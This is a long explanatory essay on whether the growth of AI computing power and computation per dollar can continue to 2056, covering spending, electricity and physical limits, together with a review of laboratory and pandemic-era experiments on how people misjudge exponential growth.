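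GPU rental prices rose in 2026 instead of falling. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that the hourly price of a GPU had risen by about 30 percent that year, most likely because of demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, argues that Nvidia's H100 was worth more in March 2026 than three years before. If computation per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, a three-year-old chip should have lost about 70 percent of its value.

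A shortage can explain both facts. Engineers keep making computation cheaper to produce, while buyers bid up the rent on existing capacity. One year of higher rents is therefore weak evidence against a law that describes change over decades, but developers paying those rents get less computing power for their money than the chip record suggests.

### Spending, cheaper chips and longer training

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the length of the training run and the speed of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips has grown by a factor of 1.69 a year, training time by 1.53 and chip speed by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, the extra chips account for about two-fifths of the growth, longer training for about a third and faster chips for about a quarter.

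The same breakdown works in money, since training compute equals spending multiplied by computation per dollar. By Epoch AI's current figures, training compute grows fivefold a year and training costs 3.5-fold, so computation per dollar must grow about 1.43-fold, close to the rate measured from chip sales. A longer run also costs more, and Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 leaves a 2.5-fold yearly rise in spending per month of training:

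5 ≈ 2.5 (spending per month) × 1.4 (training time) × 1.43 (computation per dollar)

These figures come from different samples, so the close fit is partly luck. Other estimates also attribute the largest share of the growth to spending. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, reasons that if training compute doubles every six months and chips improve only at Moore's rate, spending must rise eightfold every two years.

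Training time will probably stop growing first. A developer who waits can start with better chips and methods, so a run longer than about nine months will be overtaken by a shorter one that starts later. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach that length around May 2027, give or take about two years. If their length then kept growing 1.4-fold a year for three decades, a single run would last 18,000 years.

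Spending can grow for longer, but not for decades. Epoch AI puts investment in AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. The largest cloud companies have raised their investment by about 70 percent a year. If total investment grew at that pace, it would exceed the world's current annual output in under nine years. Funding is already getting tight. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

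Leading AI developers have some room to increase their computing power faster than the industry as a whole, because the five with the most probably used less than half the world's supply at the end of 2025. Once they have taken most of the rest, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling it every year would then require investment to more than double every year, which Epoch thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

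So the extended Moore's Law describes the only part of the growth in training compute that could plausibly last until the 2050s, and that part is little more than a fifth of the total.

### Why the older trend slowed

For about three decades, shrinking a transistor made it faster and less power-hungry as well as cheaper. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rule in 1974. Engineers were to reduce a transistor's length and width, the thickness of its insulating layer and its supply voltage by the same factor, k. The power that a switching transistor uses is roughly

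P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the number of switches per second. Shrinking divides C and V by k and lets the transistor switch k times as fast, so P falls by a factor of k². Since k² times as many transistors now fit into the same area, the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. With k at about 1.4, each generation had twice as many transistors, and each of them ran 40 percent faster on half the power.

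Zhang shows how this became a doubling of performance. Faster clock speeds raised performance by a factor of 1.4 per generation. Better designs raised it by another factor of 1.41, because a processor's performance tends to grow with the square root of its number of transistors. The combined increase was a factor of 1.97.

Around 2005 engineers could no longer lower the voltage, because a transistor at very low voltage does not switch off completely and leaks current. If V stays fixed in the formula while everything else shrinks, each transistor uses as much power as before, and a chip with twice as many transistors gives off twice the heat. Designers stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. The end of Dennard scaling also helps explain why Koomey's law slowed, since falling voltage had supplied much of the gain in efficiency.

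Using several processors speeds up only work that can be divided among them. Sorting a list benefits much less than multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. This is a large part of why AI chips kept improving quickly while the general-purpose processors in Coyle and Hampton's data almost stalled.

Cost also limits the growth of computing power. According to *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025), a leading chip factory now costs $15 billion to $20 billion, and the cost of each new generation has risen faster than exponentially. Moore based his forecast on a falling cost per component, but for memory chips that cost has stopped falling. *The Future of Memory* (2025) reports that the cost per byte of DRAM, a computer's main memory, has been flat for over a decade. Manufacturers can still shrink the memory cells, but doing so no longer makes them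 cheaper.

### The projection to 2056

Extending each rate for thirty years gives very different results.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth, 2026–2056 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density, by Zhang's estimate | over 3 years | under 1,000-fold |
| Energy efficiency, Koomey's later rate | 2.6 years | 3,000-fold |
| Moore's 1975 rate | 2 years | 33,000-fold |
| AI computation per dollar | 1.7 years | 200,000-fold |
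| Energy efficiency of the fastest AI chips, 16-bit | 1.57 years | 560,000-fold |
| AI chips sold per quarter | 9 months | 1.1 trillion-fold |
| Training compute of the largest models | 5.2 months | 7 × 10^20-fold |

Even the projection in a single row is very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the doubling time of computation per dollar is 1.4 to 2.3 years, which implies an increase of between 8,000-fold and 3 million-fold by 2056.

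The trillion-fold increase in AI computing power would be unaffordable. Even if computation per dollar grows 200,000-fold, buyers would have to spend more than five million times as much on AI chips as they do today. They now spend almost 1 percent of world output, so the total would be over 50,000 times everything the world currently produces.

Electricity supply gives a second test. The world generates roughly 31,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 3.5 million megawatts. In September 2026 the largest operating AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 946 megawatts for its computing hardware. By November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle had passed it with 1,037 megawatts. From either starting point, one data centre would need the world's entire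 electricity output after about twelve doublings. Epoch AI's power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, an error equal to about half a doubling. Epoch AI found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled about once a year. At that rate, the twelve doublings would be complete before 2040.

AI as a whole is closer to the limit. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put AI's total power at 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, less than 1 percent of the world's electricity output. Seven more doublings would bring it to about all of that output.

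Better efficiency would allow more than those seven doublings, but not nearly enough for thirty years of growth. If chip sales double every nine months, the stock of chips soon doubles at the same rate, which means forty doublings in thirty years. Efficiency improving at the AI-chip rate would provide 19 of them. The other 21 would have to come from using more power, and the world's present electricity allows only seven. The remaining 14 would require generating 16,000 times as much electricity as today, equal to about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

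A 33,000-fold rise in computation per dollar passes the same test. If energy efficiency doubles only every 2.6 years and spending on chips stays constant, the chips would draw about eleven times as much power as now, and AI would use roughly a tenth as much electricity as the whole world uses today. That is a lot, but countries have built industries on that scale in less than thirty years.

### Physical limits

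Physics sets a lower bound on the energy ordinary computing uses. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Zhang estimates that computers would reach the bound around 2050 if efficiency kept improving at Koomey's original rate.

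Figures in Del Sozzo and colleagues' study allow a rough estimate of how much more efficient chips can become. Nvidia's B300 draws 1,100 watts and can perform 4.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so each operation uses about 2.4 × 10^-13 joules, enough to erase 85 million bits at Landauer's minimum. An operation erases more than one bit. If it erases between 100 and 1,000, efficiency can double another 16 to 20 times before reaching that minimum. At 1.57 years per doubling, that would happen between 2052 and 2057. The 19 doublings in the electricity test are therefore close to the limit.

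Landauer's bound applies only to computing that erases information. A reversible computer, which could run every step backwards, would avoid it in principle, but nobody has yet built one that competes with ordinary chips.

The other well-known limits are much further away. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, and only by turning its entire mass into energy. That is about 116 doublings above the B300, or more than 230 years at Moore's rate. In 2004 Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman concluded that Moore's Law could not continue anywhere in the universe for more than about 600 years. The universe's expansion is speeding up, so distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach and any civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy.

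Spending and electricity, by contrast, would halt the growth in total AI computing power within about a decade at present rates.

### How long computation per dollar could keep rising

The best argument that growth will continue is that chip designers have spent twenty years making progress without Dennard scaling. *CMOS 2.0* (2025) describes how manufacturers produced a series of successful generations by designing the transistor and the circuit layout together instead of relying on shrinkage alone. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speeds in Nvidia's fastest chips rose by 68.7 percent a year, a little below the rate for Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling still worked.

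Prices could also fall without any technical advance. Google's TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025. Part of that gap exists because Epoch AI counts Google's chips at what they cost Google and Nvidia's at a price that includes a large profit. But if Nvidia's competitors catch up, Nvidia could cut its prices by giving up some of that profit. That would give a one-time gain of roughly one more doubling in performance per dollar.

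Kurzweil hopes that a new technology will take over from silicon. He named carbon nanotubes as a candidate in 2001, and a quarter of a century later they are still a candidate. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* cites an industry roadmap that expects conventional silicon transistors to reach their limits between about 2026 and 2028 and lists nanotubes among the main candidates to follow. There is reason to doubt those dates, since an earlier roadmap predicted that Moore's Law would end in 2021.

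One reason to expect a slowdown is that many recent gains cannot be repeated. In 2017, Nvidia added special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, which helped raise 16-bit speeds roughly tenfold. Engineers have also moved from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and now 4 bits, and they can halve the length at most twice more.

Memory is a harder problem. In Nvidia's fastest chips, the speed of 16-bit calculations doubled every 1.3 years, but the rate at which data reaches the processor from memory doubled only every 2.7 years. A chip that has to wait for data gains little from faster calculation. Each generation of the fastest chips also cost more, with launch prices rising about 23 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. Patel expects the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, to be the main constraint on AI computing by 2030.

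Zhang proposes a middle course in which growth continues but each year's percentage gain is a little smaller than the last. In his formula, the number of doublings by a given date is proportional to t / ln t instead of t, where t is the number of years since 1943. If density was doubling every two years in 1975, the formula gives a doubling time of about 2.3 years today and 2.5 in 2056, for a total gain of about 5,700-fold over the next thirty years. That is probably too high for density, since Zhang reports a current doubling time of more than three years. It seems a reasonable central guess for computation per dollar, which can also rise through better design and lower profits. Moore's two-year rate would give a gain about six times as large.

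## Laboratory experiments on judging exponential growth

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people extend an exponential trend by intuition. People usually guess too low, often by a factor of ten or more, and researchers call this tendency exponential growth bias. The argument that people expect too little of future computers relies partly on this bias.

### The pollution index

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first such experiment in 1975 in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*. They showed participants an invented index of pollution in the upper air. According to *Learning from the COVID-19 Pandemic to Address Climate Change* (2021), the index stood at 3 in 1970 and rose each year, to 7, 20, 55 and then 148 in 1974. Participants then intuitively predicted its value for 1979.

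The numbers are powers of e (about 2.72) rounded to whole numbers, so the index nearly triples every year and should reach 22,026 in 1979. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 percent of participants gave less than half of the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it (about 2,200). Someone who added the latest yearly gain of 93 five more times would have answered 613.

Wagenaar and Sagaria also gave participants special instructions about exponential growth, but this did not improve their extrapolations. Drawing the series as a graph made the answers worse. Three years later, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Han Timmers found that showing people a longer stretch of the curve does not help either.

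### Turning the series upside down

Presenting growth as a decline did help people judge it much better. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found that people estimate the product 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1 much better than the equal product 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 8, because the first few steps of the descending version already produce large numbers. Timmers and Wagenaar applied the same idea to growth in their 1977 paper *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. For example, population growth can be presented as a shrinking area of land per person. The pollution series in reverse starts at 22,026 and falls to 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403. Five years later it reaches 3, which is much easier to believe than a rise from 148 to 22,026.

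Thirty-five students in Utrecht judged 21 falling series, with 30 seconds for each and instructions not to use formal mathematics. One group predicted the value five years on, assuming nothing would stop the decline. About a quarter of them answered correctly, and most of the others came much closer than people do with rising series.

The second group had to say when the series would fall to a given level, and did even better. The correct answer was always 1980. Even the participant three-quarters of the way down the ranking answered 1980 or 1982, depending on the size of the starting numbers.

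The extended Moore's Law can also be stated as a falling series, in which the price of a fixed amount of computation keeps halving. If the Utrecht result carries over, people should find it easier to accept that a $1,000 calculation will cost about $1 after ten halvings than that $1,000 will buy about 1,000 times as much computation. They should also answer more accurately when asked for a date than for an amount, though Timmers and Wagenaar compared these two kinds of question only for falling series.

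The improvement was smaller with graphs. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 27 students pairs of curves, one rising and one falling, and asked which would reach the edge of the chart first. Both would always have reached it at the same time, so an unbiased group would have split its choices evenly. The students picked the falling curve 67 percent of the time. The preference was strong for steep curves and disappeared for shallow ones.

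In 1979 Wagenaar and Timmers ran three more experiments on what they called the pond-and-duckweed problem, which is the same as Kurzweil's lily pad story except for the plant. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2012) lists these experiments among several later studies that found the same underestimation.

### Two models of the error

Wagenaar and Sagaria summed up their participants' answers in a formula with two adjustable numbers. Later writers usually put it like this:

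b(t) = ακ(1 + ρ)^(βt)

Here κ is the starting value, ρ is the growth rate per period (1 for a quantity that doubles), t is the number of periods, and b(t) is the value a person expects at time t. The number β is the share of the exponent that the person takes into account, and α is a multiplier that can make up for some of the shortfall. Someone with α = 1 and β = 1 judges growth perfectly.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles each period for ten periods. A person with α = 1 and β = 0.5 expects it to reach 2^(0.5 × 10) = 2^5 = 32, but it actually reaches 2^10 = 1,024.

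Real participants did worse than that. Timmers and Wagenaar put α inside the power, so that it applies in every period, and give typical values of β in the 1975 study as about 0.20 for numbers and 0.04 for graphs. With α at 1, a β of 0.20 gives a pollution index forecast of 148 × e^(0.20 × 5), or about 400, which is lower even than the straight-line answer of 613. Participants differed mainly in α. Timmers and Wagenaar suspected that rising series were too hard for everyone, and that the better participants had just picked a range of larger numbers without judging the growth more accurately.

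A person described by this formula forecasts exponential growth, not linear growth. If the true doubling time is T, their forecast is exactly what they would get by multiplying correctly with a doubling time of T/β. With β = 0.5, they forecast as if a two-year doubling time were four years. Wagenaar and Timmers drew the same conclusion in 1978, arguing that people misjudge the growth factor but then apply their estimate consistently.

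Levy and Tasoff, two economists, proposed a different model that does include straight-line thinking. They imagine a saver who treats an investment as two accounts, one earning compound interest and the other simple interest, which is paid only on the original sum. If P is the starting value, i the interest rate and t the number of periods, the saver expects

V(t) = P × [(1 + αi)^t + (1 − α)it]

In this model α measures accuracy and is unrelated to the α in the older formula. A saver with α = 1 estimates growth correctly, while a saver with α = 0 expects the same amount to be added every period.

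The table applies both models to a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles each period. If each doubling takes two years, as in Moore's law, fifteen periods are thirty years.

| Periods | True value | 1975 model, α = 1, β = 0.5 | Levy and Tasoff, α = 0.5 | Levy and Tasoff, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 5.7 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 63 | 11 |
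| 15 | 32,768 | 181 | 445 | 16 |

The first row shows one of Levy and Tasoff's objections to the older model. Someone told that a quantity doubles each period should not expect 1.4 after one period, because nothing has compounded yet. They also object that the model has no place for people who ignore compounding altogether. When they tested a representative sample of Americans on financial questions and paid them for accuracy, about a third ignored it. The median α was 0.53, and 96 percent scored below 1. So the claim that people think linearly is roughly true of one American in three, at least about interest, while most of the rest allow for some compounding but not enough.

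Their other two objections concern cases where the bias makes people overestimate or underestimate in unusual ways. Something that loses 10 percent of its value every year keeps 59 percent after five years, but a person who ignores compounding expects 50 percent. The older model, in its usual form, predicts a guess above 59 percent.

The Utrecht data suggest that people make both mistakes. Timmers and Wagenaar's fitted values for the series starting near 1,000 imply that the median participant expected a quantity falling by about 10 percent a year to keep 50 percent of its value after five years, when it would keep 61 percent. For a quantity that roughly halved each year, the median answer was 10 percent, when only 3 percent would be left. Levy and Tasoff's model cannot describe the second answer, because a saver who ignores compounding and subtracts half of the original value every year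 reaches zero after two years and then goes below it.

Levy and Tasoff also find that people average growth rates by adding them up, so they think a 10 percent gain followed by a 10 percent loss leaves them where they started, when they have lost 1 percent. This mistake makes forecasts too high. In Epoch AI's chip record, price-performance grew by 6 percent a year and then roughly doubled in a single year. Someone who averages one year of each gets 53 percent a year, but the constant rate that gives the same two-year total is 46 percent. A thirty-year forecast based on 53 percent would be more than four times too high.

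A third possibility is that people fit a curve such as a parabola, which bends upward but more slowly than an exponential. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argued that a model of this kind fitted the answers in a 1983 study by Gideon Keren better than an exponential one. A parabola through the last three values of the pollution index reaches 1,483 in 1979. This answer, the straight-line answer and the 1975 model's answer of about 400 are all below a tenth of the true value. We therefore can't tell from the best-known result in this field which of the three mistakes people were making.

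### Weak points in the 1975 task

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the pollution index study became a standard illustration of why the public had been slow to react. Critics warned against treating it as settled evidence, and some of their suspicion is fair.

The correct answer depends heavily on the growth factor, which is hard to determine from the rounded numbers. The four yearly ratios are 2.33, 2.86, 2.75 and 2.69. Extended for five years from 148, the lowest gives about 10,000 and the highest about 28,000. A participant who understood that the index was multiplying, but took the factor to be 2.3, would have been among the 90 percent who gave less than half of the right answer. The share who gave less than a tenth of the right answer is less sensitive to this uncertainty, because an answer that low requires a factor under 1.72, far below any of the four ratios.

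The pollution scenario may also have lowered participants' estimates. For the "correct" prediction to come true, pollution would have to increase more than 7,000-fold in nine years. Participants might have expected factories to be closed before then, or doubted that the air could hold so much pollution, so a low answer could reflect those beliefs rather than difficulty with exponential growth. Timmers and Wagenaar told participants to assume that nothing would stop the trend, which helps, but people may not be able to set aside what they know about the world when asked.

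Participants also had to answer by intuition and got no reward for accuracy, so the task measures first impressions. People might do far better with a pencil and five minutes.

Levy and Tasoff's survey avoids nearly all of these problems. It stated the interest rates, so participants didn't have to infer a growth factor from rounded numbers and had no reason to expect the growth to stop. Participants were paid for accuracy and answered online, where they could use a calculator, a spreadsheet or help from a knowledgeable friend. Almost everyone still guessed too low. Showing some participants a graph of $100 growing at the relevant rate made no difference.

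More recently, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend scatterplots, either by pointing to the next position or by giving a number. They varied the amount of random noise and used both ordinary and logarithmic scales. People extended linear trends precisely and with little bias but again underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy, so the error can't be explained by a general inability to extend graphs. Participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* made the same error with real data, underestimating the growth of cases over five days in March 2020 by 45.7 percent.

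The bias is well established even without the 1975 study, but its size is not. The β of 0.20 was measured with a very steep series and participants who had to answer quickly, in a laboratory that ran most of the early experiments, and it should not be applied to forecasts of computing power. The Utrecht result on falling series also relies on quick intuition, but its numbers were large enough that rounding mattered little, and the correct answers were close to the figures on the page.

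### Debt and savings

If people misjudge compound growth outside the laboratory, it should cost them money. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman looked for evidence of this in the 1977 and 1983 rounds of the Survey of Consumer Finances, a large American household survey that included a question about interest rates. Levy and Tasoff (2016) report in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* that people who made larger errors on that question had more short-term debt relative to their income, saved less, held a smaller share of their wealth in stocks and had a lower net worth, but did not differ in long-term debt.

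These findings are correlations, and they rely on a crude measure, a single survey question with no payment for a correct answer. People who misjudge interest rates may also be bad with money in general. Stango and Zinman's later work, from 2011, gives better evidence of cause and effect. Before American law required lenders to disclose a loan's annual percentage rate, borrowers who made larger errors paid higher rates on personal loans. Once lenders had to disclose it, the difference in rates between these borrowers and others narrowed, as one would expect if lenders had been charging more to customers who could not work out the rate themselves.

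Levy and Tasoff found a similar pattern in their survey. Fully accounting for compounding was associated with 62 percent more savings than ignoring it completely, after they adjusted for income, age, education and other differences. Accuracy did not rise with age or education, so years of dealing with interest do not seem to correct the bias.

Interest rates, however, test people on much slower growth than that of computing power. Someone who ignores compounding expects $1 at 9 percent to become $1.90 after ten years, when it actually becomes $2.37, so the guess is a fifth too low. Computing power that doubles every two years grows by 41 percent a year, and the same person would expect it to grow about fivefold in ten years instead of 32-fold.

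### Whether people know they are wrong

People who knew they were bad at judging exponential growth could look up the answer or ask someone. In a 2016 paper, the economists Levy and Tasoff tested whether they would. They asked 96 students at the Claremont Colleges in California 32 questions about growing investments. The students could not use calculators or phones. In a typical question, they saw an asset's starting value and interest rate and had to say what fixed sum would equal its value after a given number of periods. At the end, the economists paid each student for one question chosen at random. A perfect answer earned $25, an answer 10 percent out earned $24, and one 50 percent out earned nothing.

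Before giving their final answers, the students said how much they would pay to receive the correct one. A student who expected to earn $15 unaided should offer up to $10, because the correct answer guarantees $25. On average they offered $5.70, as if they expected to earn about $19. Those who worked without help earned $11.33. By this measure, 86 percent of the students were overconfident, and the least accurate tended to be the most overconfident.

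The students could also bid for the use of a spreadsheet, and offered $4.59 on average. Those who received one did not do significantly better than those who did not, and 75 percent of them significantly overrated their ability to use it. A spreadsheet can compound interest instantly, but the user has to know what formula to enter. The formula is not obvious for several of the questions, which involved regular deposits or changing rates.

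In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer distinguish the two sources of error that the spreadsheet result suggests. Arithmetic problems come from the difficulty of multiplying in one's head, and a pocket calculator would solve them. Conceptual problems include all other errors, such as not understanding how the growth works or losing track of a complicated question. Participants answered 14 household finance questions for money and rated their confidence that each answer was within 10 percent of the correct value. They strongly overestimated their accuracy.

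Conceptual errors are the main concern in technology forecasts. Anyone who writes professionally about computers has a calculator, but has no reason to use it without suspecting an error.

### A given trend and a doubtful one

In all these experiments, the participant learns the growth rate or sees a series produced by a formula, and the experimenter scores answers on the assumption that the growth continues. A person forecasting computing power also has to judge whether the growth will continue, which is the hardest question in technology forecasting.

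Suppose the person in the earlier example, who saw computing power per dollar rise from 1 to 32 in a decade, forecasts 1,024 for twenty years later, when continued doubling would give 32,768. We cannot tell from the forecast alone why they chose that number. They may have exponential growth bias, since a person with α = 1 and β = 0.5 would extend the trend from 32 to exactly 1,024. They may judge the trend perfectly but expect it to stop after ten more years. Or they may think the growth is equally likely to continue for the full twenty years or to stop tomorrow, and have picked the midpoint between 32 and 32,768 on a logarithmic scale, which is also 1,024.

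Expecting growth to slow is often reasonable. Psychologists who study forecasting use the term "trend damping" for the habit of extending both rising and falling trends less steeply than the data warrant. Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers pointed out in 2013 that many exponential trends in real life are the early part of an S-curve, so people who are used to such curves may be right to expect a slowdown. The same habit would look like a bias in a laboratory experiment where growth never slows.

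A forecast in 2000 that general-purpose processors would soon improve more slowly would have been right. Zhang's projection of gradually slowing growth is also a defensible forecast, but an experimenter who had told participants to assume Moore's rate would mark it as a serious underestimate.

Doubt about the trend cannot fully explain why people expect too little of future computers. Levy and Tasoff's questions stated the growth rate, so participants had no trend to doubt, yet a third of them still ignored compounding. Some people who underestimate future computers are presumably making the same mistake.

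No published experiment seems to have tested exponential growth bias directly on computing power or AI progress, so it is unknown how common the bias is in those areas. Experiments on the bias have mostly used invented series, investments and epidemics, although *Intuition and exponential growth*, by Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele, names the adoption of new technologies as a process that can grow exponentially, at least for a time.

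The participants in these experiments also differ from the people whose forecasts matter most in the debate about AI. Students with 30 seconds and no calculator resemble newspaper readers forming an impression, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil worked from explicit doubling times. Engineers, officials and investors who have seen the charts but never done the calculations fall between these groups, and nobody has measured how they judge such trends.

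An experiment that separated misjudgment of exponential growth from doubt that the growth will continue would need two questions, while most forecasting surveys include only one. Participants would first estimate how much computing power a dollar will buy in twenty years if the amount keeps doubling every two years, which has a correct answer. They would then estimate how likely the doubling is to last that long.

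## Pandemic experiments on correcting the error

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers began looking for ways to reduce exponential growth bias as well as measure it, working with a real trend that was in the news every day. The literature is still small. Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, searched five databases and found about a dozen studies of the bias in epidemics.

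### Daily rates and doubling times

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, described an invented epidemic to 459 students at Swiss universities in late March 2020. In the scenario, a country has 974 cases. If it does nothing, the number grows by 26 percent a day, or doubles every three days. With hand-washing and social distancing, it grows by 9 percent a day, or doubles every eight days.

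Some students received daily growth rates and others received doubling times. In each group, some estimated the number of cases after 30 days and the rest estimated how long it would take to reach a million. The researchers excluded students of mathematics, physics and similar subjects, asked participants not to use a calculator, and paid them a fixed fee. The table gives the median answers and the percentage of students who underestimated the growth or, in the rows on slowing the disease, the benefit of slowing it.

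| Question | Correct answer | Given a daily rate | Given a doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Cases avoided by slowing the disease | about 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| Days to a million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
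| Days to a million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |
| Days gained by slowing the disease | 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

Someone who ignores compounding and adds 26 percent of 974 every day reaches about 8,600 cases after a month. The median answer of 15,000 is a little better, but it amounts to only four doublings instead of ten. Students who received the doubling time gave a median answer of 256,000, which amounts to eight. That is exactly 1,000 doubled eight times, so some of them may have rounded 974 up to 1,000 and used the right method but lost count.

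A doubling time helps because people can count doublings instead of compounding a daily rate. A number that doubles every three days doubles ten times in 30 days, which multiplies it by 1,024. A student who knows only that the number grows by about 26% a day has to multiply 1.26 by itself 30 times.

Students did worst at estimating the benefit of slowing the disease. The correct figure is the difference between the two case numbers, yet students who gave median answers of 256,000 and 15,000 for those numbers put the difference at 82,000. Most students who were asked for the benefit before the case numbers gave a smaller figure than their later answers implied.

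People could easily make the same mistake about a slowdown in computing. If the doubling time lengthens from two years to three, thirty years contain ten doublings instead of fifteen, and total growth falls by 97 percent, from 32,768-fold to 1,024-fold. Someone who hears that progress has slowed by a third may expect to lose only a third of the gain.

Students who knew about the bias still showed it. In the two groups that estimated case numbers, 83 and 91 percent thought most other participants had guessed too low, but most of those students had also guessed too low.

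### Asking for a date

Students did much better when the question was about time. The Utrecht students of the 1970s had also been most accurate with dates, but only for falling series. Schonger and Sele found the same advantage for a rising series.

Some of the improvement comes from the arithmetic. A student who thinks cases double every four days instead of three will say that the millionth case comes after 40 days, which is a third too long. The same student will say that there are 176,000 cases after 30 days, which is less than a fifth of the correct million. The sizes of the two errors are therefore not comparable.

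Comparing the shares of students who erred is fairer, because anyone who underestimates the growth should also expect a later date. With daily rates and fast growth, that share fell from 90 to 42 percent, so the students seem to have judged the growth better. The median of exactly 30 days is less impressive than it looks, because "about a month" is a natural guess. The median of 80 days for slow growth, among students who knew the doubling time, is harder to explain by luck.

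### Guessing in steps

The psychologists Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast ran three online studies of Americans in March 2020 for *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. In the first, participants guessed the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. Their average guesses lay almost on a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. So people can be wrong about an exponential trend before they try to extend it, because they picture its past as a line.

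In the second study, half the participants first read three sentences, which warned that many people imagine cases rising at a steady pace and said that cases were in fact doubling every three days. These participants gave guesses that curved upwards more than the other half's, though still less than the real figures, and they supported social distancing more strongly. The other half received neither the warning nor the doubling time, so it is unclear which of the two helped. The doubling time seems more likely, because being aware of the bias helped the Swiss students so little.

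The third study avoids this problem. Everyone saw the current total and the three-day doubling time, then forecast the total 15 days ahead. Half the participants first wrote down forecasts for four dates in between, three days apart. Their final forecasts were 173 percent higher on average than the other half's, and these participants, too, were more supportive of distancing.

Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated this study with 124 German politics students in November 2020. Politicians and journalists had been talking about exponential growth for months by then, but the students still guessed far too low. Those who worked in steps gave forecasts 142 percent higher than the rest. The researchers also told this group to double the number every three days, while the others had to work out the growth rate from two case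 counts, so the difference reflects the combined effect of working in steps and being told the doubling time.

Jäckle and Ettensperger also suspect that 10 to 15 percent of the American online participants answered carelessly, because many entered enormous numbers from the first step onwards. Such answers inflate the average, so the figure of 173 percent is unreliable. The effect is still credible, since it was nearly as large among the German students, whose answers showed no such pattern.

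The evidence that better forecasts change people's opinions is weaker. German students who worked in steps rated their approval of limits on social contact about 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale. The researchers found no significant difference for closing restaurants, compulsory masks or part-time schooling, and one positive result out of four could be due to chance.

### Linear and logarithmic charts

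Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and people extend straight lines well, so logarithmic charts should correct the bias. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues tested this with 122 volunteers. Each saw 20 charts of the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and estimated the number of cases on day 30. The charts had either a linear or a logarithmic scale, and the vertical axis ended at either 1,000 cases, which suited the data, or 10,000, which squashed the curve into the bottom of the chart when the scale was linear.

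On logarithmic charts, the volunteers came close to the right answer when cases grew by an average of 31 percent a day. At 34 percent, they were still more accurate with logarithmic charts than with linear ones. At 36 to 38 percent, logarithmic charts were clearly better than the squashed linear charts but, with one exception, had no significant advantage over linear charts whose axis fitted the data.

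The good result at 31 percent may have come about partly because the volunteers' usual tendency to guess low offset an error in the opposite direction. To imitate the real epidemic, the researchers made growth slow from 100 percent on the first day to between 22 and 29 percent by day 30. On a logarithmic chart such a curve flattens, so a reader who extended it with a ruler would have guessed too high.

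Ciccione and colleagues' experiment with scatterplots provides better support. A logarithmic scale also reduced the underestimation there, as did replacing noisy points with a clean curve. Participants who knew more mathematics made smaller errors.

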